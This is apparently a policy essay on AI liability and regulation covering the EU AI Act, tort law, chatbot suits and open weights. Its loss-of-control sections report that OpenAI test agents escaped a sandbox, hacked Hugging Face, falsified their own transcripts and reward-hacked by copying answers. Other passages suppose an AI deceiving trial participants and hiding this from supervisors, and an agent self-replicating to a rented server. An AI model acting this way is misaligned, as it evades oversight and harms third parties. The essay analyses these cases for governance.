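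Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models answer to a single enforcer, the European Commission's AI Office, rather than to national authorities. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

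These powers rest on a statute, and the developer can challenge their use in court, so they avoid most of the objections to Lutnick's letter. The Commission can make a company stop serving a model to Europeans, but the same physical limit applies, because once the company has published the parameters, a recall affects only the company's own copies.

The AI Office also has to know when something has gone wrong. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows that it is uncertain when this duty applies. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. About 1,200 agents were involved; 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified their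 own transcripts. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, though it may not have been required to.

The Act's drafters defined a serious incident before they added rules on models. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property here seems to mean physical objects, and nobody damaged any at Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

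It is also unclear whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, because it mainly covers models on the European market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The clearest reason to report the attack was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part. The AI Office might never learn of an accident involving only unreleased models. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

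California's SB 53 sets a higher bar for reporting. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It must separately report catastrophes that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer judges whether it does. These rules apply only to models above the law's compute threshold, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model behind the Hugging Face attack exceeds it.

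The Institute recommends requiring developers to report certain events whether or not they cause harm. These are any theft of unreleased parameters, any cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and any case of a model getting around its developer's controls. Developers would also have to keep reasonable procedures for detecting such events, so that they could not avoid reporting by not looking. This would make incident reporting easier to check, as the Mine Ban Treaty did for minefields, because an inspector would need to establish only that the event happened. The Institute would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's models, which makes it an entity rule, and let the state compel records and testimony.

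### Voluntary testing in the United States

The federal government has no comparable statute. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by 1 August. Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners who can use it early. The order states that it is not intended to create a licensing system.

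Companies have cooperated so far. On 26 June, before the framework was due, OpenAI showed the government its next models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. Thirteen days later, it released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. Testing before release lets officials find a bypass before hundreds of millions of people depend on the model, so a delay at that stage does far less damage than the recall in June did.

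The voluntary framework is weak because a developer can stay out of it without breaking any rule. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler at the July hearing how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The framework therefore relies on the threat of another letter like the one in June. A developer that defied that threat would give the courts their first chance to decide whether such letters are lawful.

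## Deciding who pays when harm is done

A developer that declines voluntary testing breaks no rule, but people its model injures can still sue. Tort law lets people who have suffered harm claim compensation from whoever is responsible. It needs no inspectors because the victims bring the cases. It can also prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one.

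### Careless conduct and defective products

Liability law has its own version of the division between weapons and attacks. Negligence and aiding and abetting depend on what the defendant did, while product liability depends on a defect in the thing itself. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies however careful the defendant was. Details vary between countries and between American states, but these are the usual requirements:

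| Kind of liability | What the claimant must prove | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm | Conduct |
| Aiding and abetting | Somebody else committed a wrong, and the defendant knowingly gave substantial help | Conduct |
| Product liability | The product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and the defect caused the harm | The thing |
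| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon and very risky even with reasonable care, and that risk caused the harm | The activity |

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and he is hospitalized. To prove negligence, he has to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as testing the model's medical answers before release. That takes internal documents and expert witnesses. In a product liability suit, he can focus on the chatbot rather than the developer's conduct. Many American courts would expect him to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a filter that checks doses, would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A missing warning can also be a defect.

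A finding that a product is defective is much narrower than a finding that a weapon is unlawful in itself. It applies only to one design, so the developer can add the filter and keep selling the chatbot.

Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Courts have mostly reserved it for activities such as blasting, where a company pays for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it took every precaution. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that the law should treat the development of frontier AI like blasting or keeping wild animals. A court might object that AI is too common to qualify, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. But only a few companies train frontier models, so the answer may depend on whether the court considers using AI or building it.

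### When to rely on lawsuits

A legislator can leave safety to such lawsuits or set rules in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two on four grounds.

The first factor is who knows more about the risk. A company that understands its product better than any official can choose the cheapest precautions if it has to pay for accidents, whereas a badly informed regulator will demand too much or too little. AI developers usually know their own models best, but a government may know more about some dangers, such as the step at which past terrorists failed when trying to make a pathogen.

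Another consideration is whether the injurer can pay. Liability gives a company no reason to worry about losses beyond what it owns, but regulation can require precautions regardless of the company's wealth.

A company that causes harm may also never be sued. A victim of fraud seldom knows which model wrote the email that fooled her. If the harm appears years later, the company may no longer exist. The company therefore expects to pay for only part of the damage it does.

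Liability is often cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to examine careful companies too. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to examine and a trial about the design of a neural network is expensive.

Shavell suggests that societies broadly make sensible choices between liability and regulation. They mostly leave ordinary accidents to liability and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, liability is the better fit for a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice about his boiler, and regulation is the better fit for a model that could help start a pandemic.

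### A ten-billion-dollar accident

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines injurers who cannot pay all they owe. In an invented example, a firm with $500 million runs an AI system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. A precaution costing $2 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $10 billion | $500 million |
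| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the precaution | $5 million | $0.25 million |
| Yearly saving | $5 million | $0.25 million |
| Saving minus the $2 million cost | $3 million gain | $1.75 million loss |

For society, the precaution is well worth its cost, but a firm that cares only about its own money will not pay for it. Raising the possible harm to $20 billion would not change the firm's decision, since it can still lose only $500 million.

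The firm's expected saving from a precaution is Δ*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*), where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims successfully sue, *H* is the harm and *A* is the firm's assets. Here Δ*p* is 1 in 2,000. If victims always win, the firm needs $4 billion in assets before the precaution pays for itself. If they win half the time, it needs $8 billion. The largest AI developers are worth more than that, so limited assets weaken their incentive to take precautions only when a catastrophe would cause more harm than they could pay for.

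Shavell (2005) adds that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause take up the risky activity too often. The law can require a minimum level of assets or liability insurance. If the firm had to insure the whole $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $10 million a year, and the precaution would cut it to $5 million. But the insurer must be able to check that the firm took the precaution. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and the firm will again lose its incentive to take the precaution.

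### Makers of tools that other people misuse

The person who misuses a tool is often poor, anonymous or abroad, so victims sue the company that supplied it. American courts have been reluctant to hold suppliers responsible.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because customers used it to copy television programmes. Sony won because the machine was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. By similar reasoning, a weapon is not considered inherently indiscriminate if it has some lawful use. In 2005 the makers of the file-sharing program Grokster lost because they had promoted their software as a way to get copyrighted works.

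The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, saying the companies knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms and that their algorithms recommended ISIS material. All nine justices ruled for the companies. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and the family's case rested mainly on the companies' failure to act. The justices saw no established duty for a communications service to cut off customers who use it illegally.

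Mexico lost a similar case two years later. It sued seven American gun makers for supplying dealers who, it said, sold to traffickers working for drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to argue that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). An ordinary merchant does not become liable just by knowing that some customers will commit crimes with the goods.

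The justices contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy from a 1943 case. The pharmacy had sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. A typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this was at least 300 times the usual amount of morphine. The pharmacy had also offered him discounts, pressed him to buy more and ignored warnings from the authorities. The quantity was evidence of the purpose, as it is under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

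The most recent case went furthest in limiting liability. In roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that its customers were sharing pirated music. According to the music companies, it cut off 32 subscribers for piracy in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Under the ruling, a provider that knows about its users' copyright infringement and does too little to stop it is not liable unless it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

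Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule too generous. Under it, a provider could, without liability, sell a connection to a customer who says a competitor cut him off for years of piracy. She would still have allowed liability for suppliers who know a particular customer is almost certain to break the law. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing the recipient will shoot somebody with it.

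### What these rulings leave open for AI

A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and most developers forbid criminal ones, so a developer would probably win a case like *Cox*. But the rulings concern responsibility for someone else's wrongdoing, and *Cox* covers only copyright, so a victim can still argue that the developer was itself negligent or sold a defective product. AI developers have no statute like the one that shields gun makers from most claims of that kind.

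A developer that hosts its own model also knows more than Cox did. Cox could trace piracy to a household or a coffee shop but could not tell which person was responsible. A developer can read a user's conversation with the model, and the model may have written part of the user's plan to do harm. If employees reviewed messages in which a customer prepared an attack, and the company then left the account open, its position would be closer to the pharmacy's than to Cox's.

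Like a capability trigger, liability that depends on what a company knows about its customers gives the company a reason not to find out. A negligence standard partly avoids this problem, because a court can find that a reasonable developer would have monitored its service.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The first prominent AI cases involve no criminal customer. The claimants say that the chatbot itself harmed the person using it.

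Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech, which the US constitution protects. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component and for allegedly aiding and abetting. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict and no ruling from an appeals court.

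The judge's distinction may be hard to maintain. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. Training a chatbot to agree with its users is also a design choice, but the effect appears only in what the chatbot writes.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. Their claims include negligence and product liability. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

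Misuse is a weaker defence here than in a weapons review. An Article 36 reviewer can ignore misuse, but a manufacturer generally has to guard against misuse it could reasonably foresee. OpenAI can hardly claim it could not foresee that an unhappy teenager would confide in a chatbot. It has a better argument on causation, because the Raines must show that a different design would have prevented their son's death.

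On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed eight separate suits but shared lawyers and used long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. In the same week the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three private suits for negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

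OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company conceded that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

The states have an easier task than the parents because they rely on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of misleading customers about safety, and a state can usually prove deception without showing that the product caused a particular death. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want damages, civil penalties and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models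 are aligned with human values. A court that granted this would be writing a system rule that bound only OpenAI, while a legislature could also cover its competitors.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, states that software is a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. American judges are still deciding whether software counts as a product. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

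A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To judge this, a court considers the product's foreseeable uses and how it may change by learning after release.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A system rule can therefore help victims even if no regulator enforces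 it. Postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules until December 2027 delays some of this help.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help a job applicant whom a biased program rejected or a pensioner who lost her savings by following a chatbot's investment tip. Companies cannot claim compensation. In most countries a manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of models that nobody fully understands may use this defence often. The Commission proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

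### Paying for near misses

None of this solves the problem of the $10 billion accident. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes to solve it by charging developers for catastrophes that almost happened. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. If a harm was small enough to compensate but suggested the system could have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages, an award beyond the victims' losses.

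In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

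Existing law is an obstacle to such an award. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove against a developer. The Supreme Court has also said that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and this one is 200 times the compensation. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they cannot remove a constitutional limit.

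The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty, and must make their estimate before the system has failed in a way that reveals its risks. Weil has a fair point about timing, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate the following year, while a company that has paid $2 billion because a jury chose 0.2% instead of 0.02% may not get its money back.

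The figures also depend on the near miss being certain to occur. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the system would fail in this limited way and lead to a successful suit, the developer's expected payment would be $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The jury would have to award $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the risk, and the company might be unable to pay that much.

A system that deceives its developers well enough may cause a catastrophe without any earlier failure that leads to a lawsuit. Developers could also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the small failures are linked to the risk of catastrophe, so that a developer pays most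 for failures whose prevention would also prevent a catastrophe.

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. They worry that strict liability would hold back innovation that benefits everyone. Weil would rather subsidise those benefits directly than let developers impose their risks on other people. He also points out that a negligence rule only encourages a company to adopt established precautions, whereas a company that pays for every accident gains from inventing better ones. This is his strongest point, because nobody has yet established a method for making very capable systems safe.

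He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy cover nor set aside enough capital would be unable to deploy the model. This would deal with the firm that has only $500 million, but it is a system rule triggered by capability, and someone would have to test the model to set the amount of insurance. The draft SAFE AI Act, a more modest proposal before Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

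### Protection in return for precautions

A safe harbour instead protects a company from certain lawsuits if it takes specified precautions. Ball proposes a voluntary one for frontier developers. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and certified developers could not be sued in tort when customers misuse their models. They would remain liable under civil rights and consumer protection law, so the eight states could still bring their suits.

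Ball's proposal is attractive because a developer would know in advance what it had to do, instead of learning from a jury years later. Technical specialists could also update the standards faster than a legislature could. Ball would let several certifiers compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Such a race is a real danger because developers have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Credit rating agencies that depended on fees from banks gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

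Victims would bear the cost if someone misused a certified model to harm them. A legislature could reduce their losses by keeping developers liable for gross negligence or by compensating victims from a fund that certified developers pay into.

A safe harbour also attracts companies only if they risk liability without it. Congress created one in 1998 for internet providers that cut off repeat copyright infringers. Justice Sotomayor objected that the *Cox* ruling makes it obsolete, because providers who face almost no liability have no reason to meet its conditions. If American courts treat AI developers as leniently as they treated Cox, immunity from suits over misuse will be worth little to them.

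For the same reason, the firm in the earlier example would not join a safe harbour. Its expected liability is $0.5 million a year, so even complete immunity would not persuade it to spend $2 million on the precaution. Safe harbours therefore suit frequent, moderate harms for which companies expect to pay, while precautions against rare catastrophes have to be compulsory.

Other safe harbours have looser conditions. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes by professionals who use AI, such as doctors and lawyers, if the developer publishes technical information about the model. This makes sense for a doctor who can check the model's answers and carries malpractice insurance, but it would make less sense for a patient who uses the model at home.

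### When somebody else has altered the model

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) advises legislators to identify who is best placed to prevent a harm. That is difficult when a model's weights are open. Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the altered copy to a public website. A start-up builds an app on that copy, and a customer uses the app to attack a hospital.

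The customer is plainly liable but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The start-up is an easier target, since it sold a product without safeguards and could have tested it. The hobbyist may have been negligent, but is probably anonymous and has few assets. The website would cite *Taamneh* in its defense, unless it promoted the altered model as a hacking tool.

The original developer probably has the most money. In a product liability suit, it would argue that its model was safe when released and that the hobbyist created the defect. American courts often accept a substantial alteration as a defence, though less readily if the manufacturer could have foreseen it. Developers know that people routinely strip refusals from open models, so a victim could argue that safeguards this easy to remove are themselves a defect. She could also claim that publishing such a capable model was negligent.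 Either way, she would have to persuade the court that the hobbyist's and the attacker's actions did not break the chain of causation. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model to build a biological weapon.

Europe's directive gives a clearer answer in some of these cases. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The start-up would therefore have to compensate a patient injured in the attack if the patient could prove that the app was defective. The directive is less clear on whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away a model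 to attract customers to its other services.

Safe harbours don't fit open models well either. Ball notes that their developers often cannot monitor use or guarantee that safeguards stay in place, both of which a certifier would want to check. Compulsory insurance has a similar problem. A company that hosts its model can buy a year's cover and withdraw the model if the premium rises, but a publisher of open weights would need cover for every later version anyone might make, for as long as copies exist.

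## Matching AI harms to the kind of rule

A drafter can ask six questions about a particular harm to choose between a system rule and a use rule. In these questions, the "user" is whoever deploys the AI system, so for recruitment software it is the employer, not the applicant.

| Question | Favours a system rule | Favours a use rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm need a person who intends it? | No | Yes |
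| Can the user see and prevent it? | No | Yes |
| Does the system have lawful uses worth keeping? | Few or none | Many |
| Can anyone undo the harm or pay for it? | No | Yes |
| How few parties control the point where someone could stop it? | A handful of suppliers | Only the users, who are many |
| Can the authorities find the wrongdoer afterwards? | No | Yes |

The answers should not be added up, because they settle different things. Whether the harm can be undone affects when the law should step in. It should act before a harm like a pandemic occurs, because no penalty brings back the victims. The number of lawful uses a system has affects how strict a system rule can be. The law can ban a system with hardly any, but should require tests, safeguards or user vetting for one with many. The number of parties in control affects whether a system rule can work. Once a model's weights are public,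 a ban will not keep it from a determined criminal, however bad the harm.

When the answers are mixed, both kinds of rule are generally needed. If a harm happens only when someone commits a crime, but nobody can undo it, the law should punish the criminal and also require the supplier to take precautions.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted or can readily stop. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which made the attack public on 16 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded actions and an intruder that spread through several internal networks over a weekend. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it.

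Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have so that it could test the agents' hacking ability. After getting out of the test environment, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in to get them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to attack another company.

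Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's August technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets, such as login credentials, stored in OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents at OpenAI began an intrusion that gave them administrator access to part of the company's cloud. Hugging Face found that the attackers had reached five customer datasets, but found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model that caused most of the damage.

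Nobody at OpenAI intended this, and training seems to be part of the cause. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their environment when their proper tools did not work, and sometimes earned a reward for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but broke into the original, copied the answer and got credit for finishing the task. A customer who later used a model with this habit would not have caused the habit and could not remove it.

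People disagree about whether the user could have prevented the attack. OpenAI was both the developer and the user. In late May one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), while OpenAI calls it "unprecedented". The warnings support California on the escape, because a careful tester would have stopped the test by the end of June. But a customer running the same model would have had no security team watching it and would have been much less likely to notice a problem.

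The models have many lawful uses, and so did the test. A ban on running models without safeguards would have prevented this accident, but also the evaluations that a capability trigger depends on. A better law would set conditions for testing, such as a sealed environment, live monitoring by someone with the authority to stop the test, and a compulsory pause after an alarm. Public bodies should meet the same conditions. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists the UK AI Security Institute alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures last summer.

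Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its passwords, and OpenAI can afford to compensate it. The next set of agents might get into a hospital's network, where the damage could be permanent. For now, only a few companies train models capable of such an attack, and they can be held responsible for it because they keep records of what their agents do.

These answers favour a system rule on what training rewards and an entity rule on how a developer contains and monitors its agents. Both need to apply before release. KQED reports that California's duty to report safety incidents expressly excludes evaluations like the OpenAI one that caused this accident.

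### Who answers for an agent's break-in

Criminal law is hard to apply to the incident because it is designed for acts that a person meant to commit. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the law professor Paul Ohm suggests replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports. He told a Senate hearing that the result would read like an indictment containing a confession. But under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the present statute.

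Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, replies that only the first company could claim ignorance. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their models also hacked other organisations during tests, so every developer now knows it can happen. This is a good argument for calling the next accident reckless but a weaker one for calling it intentional, because a developer can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that they are inside someone's server at the time.

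Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. This is a purpose test, like Britain's offence on image generators, and it would not cover OpenAI's agents. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October, would instead hold companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems.

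Without waiting for Congress, California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

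California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court might count differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, and California also wants the company to give up its profits from the alleged violations. The state's most useful request is for an order to change how OpenAI develops and tests models, but like the orders that the eight states want, it would bind only OpenAI.

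California could find a defendant, but Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines a harder case, in which an agent copies itself to a rented server and pays the bill from a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls. Nobody has documented such an agent, although Lopez, who founded an institute that works on legal frameworks for AI, thinks existing technology would allow it. The company that rents out the server could still switch the server off if it knew about the agent, but there might be nobody to sue for what the agent had already done. This possibility strengthens the case for acting while the agent still has an owner.

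### Biased decisions about jobs and loans

Suppose an employer uses a language model to choose which of 1,000 applicants to interview. The model picks 120 of the 600 men, or 20%, and 56 of the 400 women, or 14%, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination, so the employer should find out why the rates differ. If a colleague uses the same model to translate invoices, any preference the model has for men does no harm there.

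The employer may not have intended to discriminate, which on its own would favour a system rule. The other answers mostly favour a use rule. The employer can find the problem by doing the same calculation, though a rejected applicant cannot. The model has many harmless uses. The employer can reconsider or compensate the women it turned away, and the authorities know where to find the employer, provided the law made it keep records. The same goes for a bank that refuses loans.

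Testing the model before release would not be enough, because the result depends on what the employer asks for. If the employer tells the model to prefer candidates without career gaps, it will reject more women who took time off to raise children. Another employer might use the same model with different instructions and have no problem.

A small firm may not be able to see the bias either. If it has ten male and ten female applicants and interviews two men and one woman, the women's rate is half the men's, but interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. A company that sells hiring software to 500 such firms could pool the results for 10,000 applicants and find a pattern that no single firm could. A good rule therefore makes large employers check their own results and suppliers of hiring software check results across all their customers. Both duties come from using AI for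 hiring, so the developer of the underlying model has no extra duties merely because someone could use it that way.

Few people who have studied this problem want to ban the models. They disagree about whether wrongdoers will be caught if the law relies on victims to sue. That is doubtful in hiring, because each applicant sees only the decision on their own application.

### Surveillance and military use by a state

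A use rule normally relies on the government to catch offenders, which is a problem when the government is the user. When Anthropic, as a supplier, tried to set the rule instead, it got into a dispute with the Pentagon.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the American military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic later demanded assurances that the government would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for those purposes, so the two sides were arguing mainly about who could decide how Claude was used.

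On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later described the ban more narrowly. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said a contractor could still use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a military system under a general licence.

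Two courts then reached opposite results. According to Anthropic's (2026) appeal brief, the government had designated it under two statutes, so one challenge went to a federal district court in California and the other to the appeals court in Washington. In August the California judge ruled for Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge found no credible threat behind the designation, only retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that this made the designation an unconstitutional punishment for protected speech.

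On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court had refused in April to suspend the designation. MeriTalk reports that the court was reluctant to have judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

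Both rulings can stand because the legal questions differed. The California judge examined why the government had acted, while the Washington majority examined what Anthropic could do to its product. The rulings leave other suppliers unsure what will happen if they insist on limits. Whatever the government's motives were, the worry about the product is reasonable, because an army does not want its supplier to be able to switch off a model in the middle of a war. In June, a developer's control over a hosted model allowed the government to have it switched off within hours.

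Five of the answers look much like those for an ordinary use rule. An official has to order mass surveillance, and that official can see it and stop it. The model used for surveillance can also translate documents and plan deliveries. The government can compensate someone it wrongly watched, though not someone it wrongly killed. A few developers supply the best models, but they have little control because the government can buy from a competitor. But finding the wrongdoer is difficult, because the evidence may be secret and the people who hold it work for the wrongdoer.

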